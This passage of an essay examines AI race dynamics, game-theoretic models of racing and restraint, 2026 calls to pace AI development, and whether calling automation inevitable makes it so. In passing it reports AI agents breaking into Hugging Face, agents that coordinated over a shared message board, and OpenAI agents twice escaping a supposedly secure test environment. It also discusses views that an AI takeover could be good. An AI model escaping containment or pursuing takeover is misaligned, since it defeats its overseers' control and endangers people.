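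A country that falls behind might catch up. Erdil pointed out that Britain and the Netherlands were the first countries to grow rapidly in the Industrial Revolution, and that others had to catch up. He expected something similar with AI, because laws and customs would slow its use in some countries.

He thought explosive growth needed only one willing country. Patel asked what would happen if the United States disliked such growth in the United Arab Emirates and imposed an embargo. Besiroglu agreed that an embargo could plausibly prevent the growth, but added that other countries would also be tempted to copy it once they saw it. Erdil considered regulation the best argument against explosive growth. He said it wasn't unreasonable to give a 10–20% chance that countries would coordinate well enough to prevent it. This is hard to reconcile with the essay the founders published six months later,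 in which they called the future course of civilization already fixed.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how safety is affected when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

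A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 1. With full precautions A scores −0.2 and B scores −0.5, so A would win safely. But B can overtake A by cutting its safety level below 0.7, and then A has to cut its own to stay ahead. This continues until A's safety level is 0.3. A now scores 0.5, which B could match only by dropping all precautions, and B gains nothing by winning if disaster is certain. A wins the race, with a 70% chance of disaster.

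If enmity is 0.5, B gets half as much from A's success as it would from its own, so it has less reason to gamble. A can then keep its safety level at 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. In general, when everyone's capability is public,

leader's safety level = lead over the second team / *e*

up to a maximum of 1. A longer lead makes the leader more careful, and greater enmity makes it less careful.

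Armstrong and his co-authors also consider teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. They assume that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and *µ*, so a high *µ* means that capability matters a lot compared with cutting corners. All *n* teams choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. At the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, the gain equals the loss:

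*s* × *e* / *µ* = 1/*n*

The safety level is therefore *µ*/(*e* × *n*), and the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*e* × *n*), or zero if *µ* is at least *e* × *n*. The following table gives the chance of disaster for *µ* = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
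| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams, more enmity and, more surprisingly, more information about capabilities all raise the risk here. A team has a reason to skimp on safety if it knows that it is weak, or that it leads but a rival is close behind. However, extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At *µ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

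These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and aren't predictions about real developers. In the model, there is a single winner and every precaution slows development. Real precautions can also make a product better, since customers want agents that do what they ask. The model is still useful for finding ways to make a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims, and that trust between teams could let them agree on more safety than any of them would choose alone.

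### A supplier to every developer

Now suppose a supplier sells training environments to both A and B. If the environments raise each team's capability by 0.1, A's lead stays at 0.3 and the chance of disaster stays at 70%. If they instead raise each team's capability by 10%, the lead grows to 0.33 and the chance of disaster falls to 67%. In this model, a supplier that helps both teams equally doesn't increase the risk and may slightly reduce it.

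Acceleration does harm if it helps the team that is behind. If B's capability rises to 0.6 and A's stays at 0.8, the lead shrinks to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. Google's deal with Mechanize may be a real example, since Google was trying to catch up in programming. A supplier can also enable new teams to enter the race.

However, the model does not account for when AGI arrives. If two developers would build AGI in 2035 and 2036, and acceleration moves those dates to 2031 and 2032, the leader is still one year ahead, but everyone has four years less to make AGI safe. A supplier that speeds up every developer by 5% cuts about five weeks from a two-year wait. By the rough estimate given earlier, Mechanize's own share would be less than one day. The effect becomes large only when many companies do the same.

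Faster AI could also speed up safety research, which would make up for some of the lost time. It is less likely to speed up legislatures and treaty negotiations, since people need time to persuade each other and to decide whether they trust the other side.

The importance of the lost weeks depends on how people would use them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) estimates that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months a badly behaved group of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. If he is right, a few weeks matter much more now than when the founders expected the complete remote worker to arrive in the 2040s.

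### Whether moving early could make things safer

One argument for moving early is that chips keep improving during a pause. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, a developer with a constant budget can afford 16 times as much after ten years. If governments then lifted all limits at once, the developer could move straight to a model trained with 16 times the computation, and nobody would have had a chance to learn from the models in between. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues along these lines that a temporary pause makes a sudden jump more likely. One commenter who favored international limits on very large models agreed on this point.

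This is a good reason not to end a pause all at once. Governments could raise the limit in steps, or restrict chips as well as training. The search by AI Impacts suggests that technologies rarely catch up quickly after a pause. It also isn't clear that acceleration would leave less unused computing power. Better training environments help developers get more out of the chips they have, but also make AI more profitable, which gives companies a reason to buy more chips.

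Erdil doubts the value of a pause because he thinks researchers need advanced models to study. He told Patel that people working on alignment in 2016, with that year's computing budgets, would have discovered none of what later proved useful. Amodei similarly thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when studying AI models to learn about the dangers of powerful agents was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he says today's models offer almost endless insight. Erdil may still be right about a pause of 10 or 20 years, but Amodei's argument seems better for a pause of one or two years, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face gave researchers plenty to study.

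Developers also say that if they slow down, less careful ones will take the lead. The racing model partly supports this argument, because a longer lead lets the leader take more precautions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that a careful company can influence the others. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that other companies then become much more interested in those practices. This works better for a company in the lead, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

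A company has an obvious interest in believing that the world is safer when that company is winning the race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was leading and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He also denies that anything about AI's future is inevitable, because regulations determine which uses of a technology make money. Mechanize can't easily use the argument about careful developers, because a supplier that sells to everyone does nothing to keep the careful ones ahead.

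Finally, a short lead may not matter much. Patel suggested that being a year ahead during explosive growth could let one country decisively win a war against another. Erdil expected some arms racing but doubted that a year's lead would be enough. If today's China had only the weapons it had in 1990, he said, its nuclear missiles might still deter an attack.

At 3% growth, an economy takes almost nine years to grow as much as it would in one year at 30%. A one-year lead could therefore equal about nine years of ordinary growth. That is a large lead but much less than the 35 years in Erdil's example, so his doubt is reasonable. However, economic growth is only a rough guide to military strength, and AI might find a way to disable missiles that was impossible with older technology.

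If Erdil is right, there is less reason to fear a rival who fully automates labor first, so racing is less dangerous. But a country that slows down for a year also gives up less. If the founders dismiss the danger of a race because a short lead matters little, they can't also warn that even a short delay would be ruinous.

### Attempts to slow down in 2026

Leaders of AI companies had already expressed interest in a slower pace. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought a slightly slower pace might be better for society, and that Amodei would prefer one if it could be enforced across competitors. But in January 2026, Amodei called a substantial slowdown untenable.

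That summer, according to Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self improvement*, more than 1,300 employees of US frontier AI companies signed an open letter. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the letter. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean influencing when developers build AI above a given level of capability, either in one country or internationally.

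The signatories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. This is good evidence that race dynamics are real, because it comes from people who experience them in their jobs. It also shows that many of those racing would like to slow down if the others did too. That makes the race easier to end, but each company still needs to know that its rivals are keeping to the agreement.

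Concern grew as details of the Hugging Face break-in came out. Zvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had spent months training models that could use a shared message board, and discovered this only after the attack. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

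On 12 September, Amodei published his call for developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the break-in might have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Hassabis responded favorably the same day.

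Outside evaluators could give companies the assurance they lack about their rivals' precautions. In the racing model, teams become more reckless when they learn each other's capabilities, but Armstrong and his co-authors don't consider what happens when teams can check each other's precautions. If A could see that B was keeping its safety level at 1, A wouldn't need to lower its own.

Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers to AI services sued the companies on 18 September over the public agreement. They argued that a joint slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable and break antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to compete less. They didn't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

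Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to stifle competition.

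Hawley's worry is reasonable, since companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop AI could also use the discussions to keep prices high or shut out newcomers. But the dispute makes the race look less inevitable, because part of the pressure to keep racing comes from a statute that requires rivals to compete, which Congress can amend.

Companies can also pause while their rivals continue. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped from a supposedly secure test environment. This counts against the idea that competition makes any unilateral pause impossible. It is weaker evidence that a company would pause for a year, which would give its rivals time to overtake it.

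On 29 September the White House gathered technology leaders to mark an agreement on AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord between Trump and six AI companies that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Six rivals can evidently agree on safeguards quickly when the government invites them to. Agreeing to slow down is harder because it requires a company to give up more than an audit does, and this government wanted the companies to go faster.

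The US government has been much more willing to slow its rivals. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Amodei wants it to keep doing so. Chinese developers have got around the controls partly by using data centers abroad.

Chip controls don't need the consent of the developers they are meant to slow, but they are a way to compete in the race rather than an agreement to slow it. In the racing model, a longer American lead would allow more precautions, while greater hostility would lead to fewer. If the lead and the hostility both doubled, the chance of disaster would stay the same. The extra lead would also reduce the risk only if American developers used it for safety, which the controls don't require.

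Some of them might do so anyway. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue, or a large part of its lead, for its mission. That is a chief executive's account of his own company, but together with OpenAI's pauses it suggests that competition doesn't determine everything a developer does.

By the end of November, Amodei had turned his proposal into an outline for legislation. It would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He still considers stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first. A law would bind American developers' domestic competitors without a private agreement that might break antitrust law, but it wouldn't bind developers in China.

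*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also finds restraint hardest to achieve internationally, though it argues that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. So far, the United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It lets the two governments warn each other, and a broader agreement would need something like it to work, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

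## Whether calling it inevitable helps make it so

How fast AI developers go depends partly on what they expect everyone else to do. If enough people believe that full automation is coming whatever they decide, their belief could help bring it about.

Robert Merton, whom the founders quote on simultaneous discovery, also named this process in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He described a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his main example, depositors hear a rumor that a sound bank is in trouble and withdraw their money. No bank can repay everyone at once, so it fails. Similarly, two countries that think war between them is inevitable may build up arms against each other until they go to war.

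A prophecy fulfills itself only if belief in it changes what people do, and what they do changes the outcome. Predictions about Halley's comet can't fulfill themselves, because nothing people do affects its orbit. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, suggests asking whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. For AI, the answer depends on the prediction. Companies have such strong reasons to build AGI that it would probably exist someday even if few people now thought it inevitable. But a prediction that nobody will ever agree to slow down could easily discourage people from seeking an agreement. Talk of inevitability therefore probably affects when full automation arrives, and under what rules, more than whether it arrives.

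Biggs adds that the people involved misunderstand what is happening. Depositors in a bank run think they have discovered that the bank was weak, when they are ruining it themselves. Developers who speed up because they expect their rivals to do so may see those rivals speed up in response and conclude that their expectation was right all along. Merton noticed that the person who made the prediction will also cite the result as proof. But an outcome that happened only because people expected it was not inevitable in the founders' sense, since Barnett and his co-authors say full automation will come "regardless of what choices we make now".

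### Two games

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to hold back or race. The table shows how good each outcome is for the developer making the choice.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 7 | 4 |

Let *q* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 7*q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 4 + 3*q*. Holding back is better if

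10*q* > 4 + 3*q*

which means that *q* must be more than 4/7, or about 57%.

If each developer thinks there is a 70% chance that the other will hold back, holding back has an expected payoff of 7 and racing 6.1, so both hold back and each get 10. Suppose somebody then persuades them that the chance is only 50%. Holding back now has an expected payoff of 5 and racing 5.5, so both race and each get 4. Only the developers' expectations have changed, while the technology, the laws and the payoffs are the same. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma.

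When there are more developers, a smaller drop in each one's chance of holding back can make racing the better choice. Suppose a developer has five rivals, any one of which could undo the others' restraint by racing. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is 59%, which is just high enough for the developer to hold back too. If each rival's chance drops to 89%, the chance that all five hold back falls to 56%, and racing becomes the better choice.

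If racing while the other holds back is worth 12 instead of 7, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth 4 + 8*q*, which is more than the 10*q* from holding back, whatever the probability *q*. Telling these developers that their rivals will never hold back doesn't change their choice, because they would race even if they were certain that their rivals would hold back.

### Which game developers are in

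*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that advocates of racing wrongly assume it is a prisoner's dilemma, and that racing makes rivals more likely to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that governments face a trust dilemma over superintelligence. If superintelligence would give its first owner complete military dominance, a country that tried to build it might provoke an attack by its rivals. A country that succeeded might lose control of the system, and even a controlled system could give a few people the power to end democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each government would rather nobody built it.

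In their numerical example, a government gets 10 if both governments hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. It should then hold back if it sees at least an 11% chance that the other will too, so inspections wouldn't have to be very reliable. The weak point is the assumption that racing alone is worth so little. A government that expected to win safely might value it far more.

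So the developers' choice depends heavily on how dangerous they think racing is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Suppose we add that risk to the prisoner's dilemma above, so that if anyone races, there is a 15% chance of a disaster worth −10 to each side. Racing alone is then worth 0.85 × 12 − 0.15 × 10, or 8.7, which is less than the 10 from joint restraint. The game becomes a trust dilemma, in which holding back is better if the rival has at least a 72% chance of doing the same. If the players think the risk is only 5%, racing alone is worth 10.9 and they are still in a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma at a risk of about 9%.

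Someone who thinks the danger is very small might prefer joint racing to joint restraint. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always choose the safe option earn 59 on average, while two who always choose the unsafe one earn 68 if they avoid disaster. Joint safety therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the unsafe players' risk of disaster is above 13%. Barnett, who thinks extinction is very unlikely and delay very costly, presumably believes that joint racing is also the better choice in reality. People who agree with him would not need to be told that automation is inevitable in order to support it.

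Talk can also matter outside the trust dilemma. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, countries are more inclined to race if they are confident that superintelligence can be built. An essay that calls advanced AI inevitable may increase that confidence as well as lower people's hopes that rivals will hold back. In the model, a race is most likely when the two sides are almost level, as the leading American developers are.

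It is hard to tell which game developers are in from what they say. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed the 2026 letter about pacing AI development, but people in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome an enforceable agreement, since joint restraint is better than joint racing in both games. Developers who race out of fear would stop if their rivals had already stopped, even if nobody could punish them for continuing, while those who race because they want to win would carry on.

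The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* takes the pessimistic view that the United States and China will both race to build AGI, even knowing that it is unsafe, because the first country to have it would gain so much. This may be right, but the paper emphasizes each side's fear that the other will get there first as the reason for the race, and that fear would also produce a race in a trust dilemma.

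OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were a small test of whether it and its rivals face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. If rivals had evidence that training had stopped, speeding up to take advantage would suggest a prisoner's dilemma, while slowing down would suggest a trust dilemma. But a pause of a few weeks is too short to tell, because a rival can't speed up much in that time even if it wants to. A pause of several months, confirmed by outside evaluators, would be a better test.

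### Recruits and investors

Talk of inevitability could also bring automation closer by attracting people and money. The founders end their essay with a job advertisement, which Drago thinks is deliberate. He argues that AI companies are short of talent rather than money, so they need talented people to believe that refusing to help is pointless. He calls this belief their "most effective recruiting tactic". He doesn't show that it works better than a salary of up to $500,000, but it might well reassure an engineer who wants the salary and has doubts about the work.

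One company's essay can't have much effect this way if the whole company moves full automation by only a few days. A belief common throughout the industry could matter much more. Suppose a tenth of AI researchers would leave if they thought leaving made a difference, and that progress would slow by a tenth without them. A ten-year wait for full automation would become about 11.1 years. Each of these researchers could correctly say that one departure would hardly matter, but by staying they would together bring full automation forward by more than a year.

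The effect of predictions on investment is clearest in the chip industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the rate to every two years. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps showing what each part of chipmaking had to achieve, and by when, to keep up that pace. This let a company that made lenses or chemicals invest years ahead, because it could expect everyone else to be ready at the same time. Moore came to regard his law as more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, since companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it.

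Still, chipmakers could not make every prediction come true. They also expected processors to run at ever higher clock speeds, but progress nearly stopped in the mid-2000s because the chips got too hot. The roadmaps probably helped companies reach physically possible goals sooner. Unlike depositors in a bank run, the companies knew that their own plans were keeping the trend going, so Biggs would not count Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy in the strict sense. It is more like driving on the left in Britain, which people do because they know that everyone else does.

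Belief can also raise money for something that doesn't work. Biggs gives the example of Charles Ponzi, who promised investors in Boston a 50% return in 45 days and paid the early ones with money from later ones. The payments convinced more people to invest, until the scheme collapsed. Money for AI, by contrast, buys chips and data centers that developers can use, so investors' belief can speed up progress as well as raise share prices. But if full automation turned out to be much harder than investors expected, they would stop paying for it, and the prophecy would fail.

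Some forecasters also invest in what they predict. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published an essay, "Situational Awareness", which called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy to keep the United States ahead of China. Shortly afterward he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers. It now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. He profits if other investors believe his forecast, though that doesn't make it wrong.

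### Voters and officials

If people think full automation is unavoidable, they may stop asking governments to do anything about it. Many want governments to act. Roussel and colleagues cite polls in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and about 60% of respondents supported a six-month pause in 2023. These polls don't measure whether people think what they want is possible. Someone who wants a pause but considers it hopeless has little reason to write to a senator or vote on the issue, and the senator may then conclude that nobody cares.

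One could measure this effect by giving some randomly chosen voters the founders' argument and comparing their support for regulation with that of voters who hadn't read it. Biggs warns that people in experiments often suspect a trick, so the effect of such beliefs may be larger in ordinary life. Voters might also react in the opposite way. Merton mentions the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that changes people's behavior so much that it doesn't come true. A warning that AI will soon take everybody's job could make voters demand a law to prevent it. The founders' essay provoked opponents, including Drago, who ends his reply by urging readers to prove the founders wrong.

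Lobbyists who oppose AI regulation more often warn officials about losing a race with China. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favor regulating AI take a different view when he brings up China, according to Responsible Statecraft. His firm paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, and the site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, though he gave other reasons. Lawfare describes the idea of a race with China as central to the Trump administration's move toward deregulation.

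People who talk of a race think it matters who builds advanced AI first, while the founders' premise 4 implies that only the date is undecided. But both groups say that others will press ahead regardless, which makes restraint seem pointless.

### The story of a race with China

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh considered the risks of talking about an AI race as well as those of an actual one, including less care over safety and a greater chance of conflict. By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh was calling the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because it could be self-fulfilling.

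He and Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, argued in The Wire China that year that China did not appear to be racing toward AGI. Most of the government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was close, and its plans focused on using AI throughout the economy. According to a Transformer article based on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, the government had also made no concerted effort to pool computing power, as a national AGI project would require. China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI, though the five-year plan published in March 2026 refers to exploring ways to develop it.

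The evidence that China isn't racing to build AGI is stronger for its government than for its companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion, though American companies were spending far more. Even if the Chinese government wasn't racing in 2025, it could still decide to start.

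Talk of a race could itself persuade China to start one. In 2025 the White House published an AI plan that began by declaring the United States was in a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is only one person's account. If China did drop its safety measures in response, American officials would feel that they had been right about the race.

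Even so, the story about China explains only part of the race. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves write that American companies are racing each other, with Chinese AGI as the justification. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still compete for customers if nobody mentioned China, though they would have one less argument against laws that would slow them all down.

### Whether insiders deserve more belief

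When the founders of an AI company say that full automation is inevitable, many people take it more seriously than if a journalist had said it. This is partly reasonable, because people who train AI agents know how quickly the agents improve and which problems remain. But the inevitability argument also depends on whether two governments can keep a treaty, and training agents doesn't make someone an expert on that.

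Insiders also have something to sell. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that one of the officials later decided the claim was just a sales pitch.

An insider can be sincere and still be a poor guide. Biggs imagines several homeopaths whose remedies have no physical effect. Those who believe most in their remedies will convince more patients, and those patients will feel better because they believe. These homeopaths will thrive without deceiving anyone on purpose. Investors and recruits may favor confident founders in the same way. Certainty would then be common among successful founders even if the evidence didn't justify it.

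Insiders who predict automation are also partly announcing their own plans. Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize say that somebody will build agents that replace workers, and they are helping to build those agents. Rivals have good reason to believe that Mechanize won't hold back, because it has said so. But its statements are evidence of what the founders intend, not evidence that the outcome is inevitable, and intentions can change. In January 2026 Amodei called a substantial slowdown untenable, and eight months later he asked the whole industry to go more slowly.

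### The lazy argument

Drago argues that the founders are inconsistent, because they wouldn't need to work for full automation if they really thought it was inevitable. He compares them to Marx, who called the workers' revolution a law of history but also wrote a pamphlet to encourage it, and to Calvin, who preached constantly even though he believed God had already decided who would be saved.

This is a version of what ancient philosophers called the lazy argument, according to which if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed that everything is fated, answered in the third century BC that some events are fated only together with others. If Milo is fated to wrestle at the Olympic Games, he is also fated to have an opponent, because he can't wrestle without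 one. Likewise, you may be fated to recover because you are fated to call the doctor. Calvinists similarly held that God had chosen preaching as a means of saving people.

People can believe an outcome is inevitable and still work for it. Biggs thinks the belief can even strengthen their effort, because theories such as Marxism motivate people by presenting the future as both certain and good. Drago is right that the global revolution never came, but Marxists did take power in Russia and China, so their belief changed history, though not in the way Marx had predicted.

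The founders have a simpler answer to Drago. They don't claim the date is fixed, so they can work to bring it forward without contradicting themselves.

Chrysippus's reply does raise a problem for a different part of the founders' argument. If full automation will come only because people work for it, then whether it comes depends on what they choose. The founders can say that no particular person is needed because someone else will always step in, but that is a prediction about other people's choices, which depend partly on what those people believe. An engineer who joins because "someone else will do it anyway" helps make that prediction true.

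### The charge of rationalization

Kulveit explains the essay less charitably. He thinks that when people have staked their careers, money and status on making human labor worthless, their minds will work hard not to see that they have a choice. On this view, the founders believe in inevitability because it makes them feel better about what they do.

One reply was that the founders had held similar views well before they started Mechanize. There is some evidence for this in Barnett's case, since he was already arguing against an indefinite pause in 2023. He also published his estimate that wages might fall below subsistence three months before announcing the company, which someone trying to avoid uncomfortable thoughts about automation would be unlikely to do.

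Kulveit answered by citing Barnett's 2023 comment about people retiring and eventually losing control to AIs. Barnett had called this outcome "very bad" and said he wasn't sure what to do about it. He gave it no more than a 50% chance, mainly because people could use AI to see the danger coming and work out how to prevent it. Kulveit pointed out that Barnett had therefore known a reason the outcome was avoidable, and that this reason is missing from the 2025 essay.

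Barnett replied that his views had changed on a variety of questions, but less than Kulveit thought. In another comment from 2023 he had written that a peaceful AI takeover would be good. He said the comment Kulveit quoted was poorly worded because it did not separate a peaceful transfer of power from a violent one. This explains only part of the difference, since the scenario he called very bad begins with people giving up power peacefully. His view of what to do seems to have changed most. In 2023 he was looking for ways to prevent the outcome, and by 2025 he thought that violent disempowerment was unlikely and that a pause would hardly reduce the danger.

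The dates make it unlikely that the founders invented their views to justify the company. It is at least as plausible that they started the company because of their views. But people can rationalize beliefs they already have, and someone whose income depends on a conclusion has less reason to keep looking for objections to it.

The founders' motives don't matter much where readers can check the argument for themselves, for example by confirming that lawyers for Bell and Gray went to the patent office on the same day. But the founders also ask readers to trust their judgment when they say that the benefits of full automation will probably far exceed costs they never examine, and their motives matter more there.
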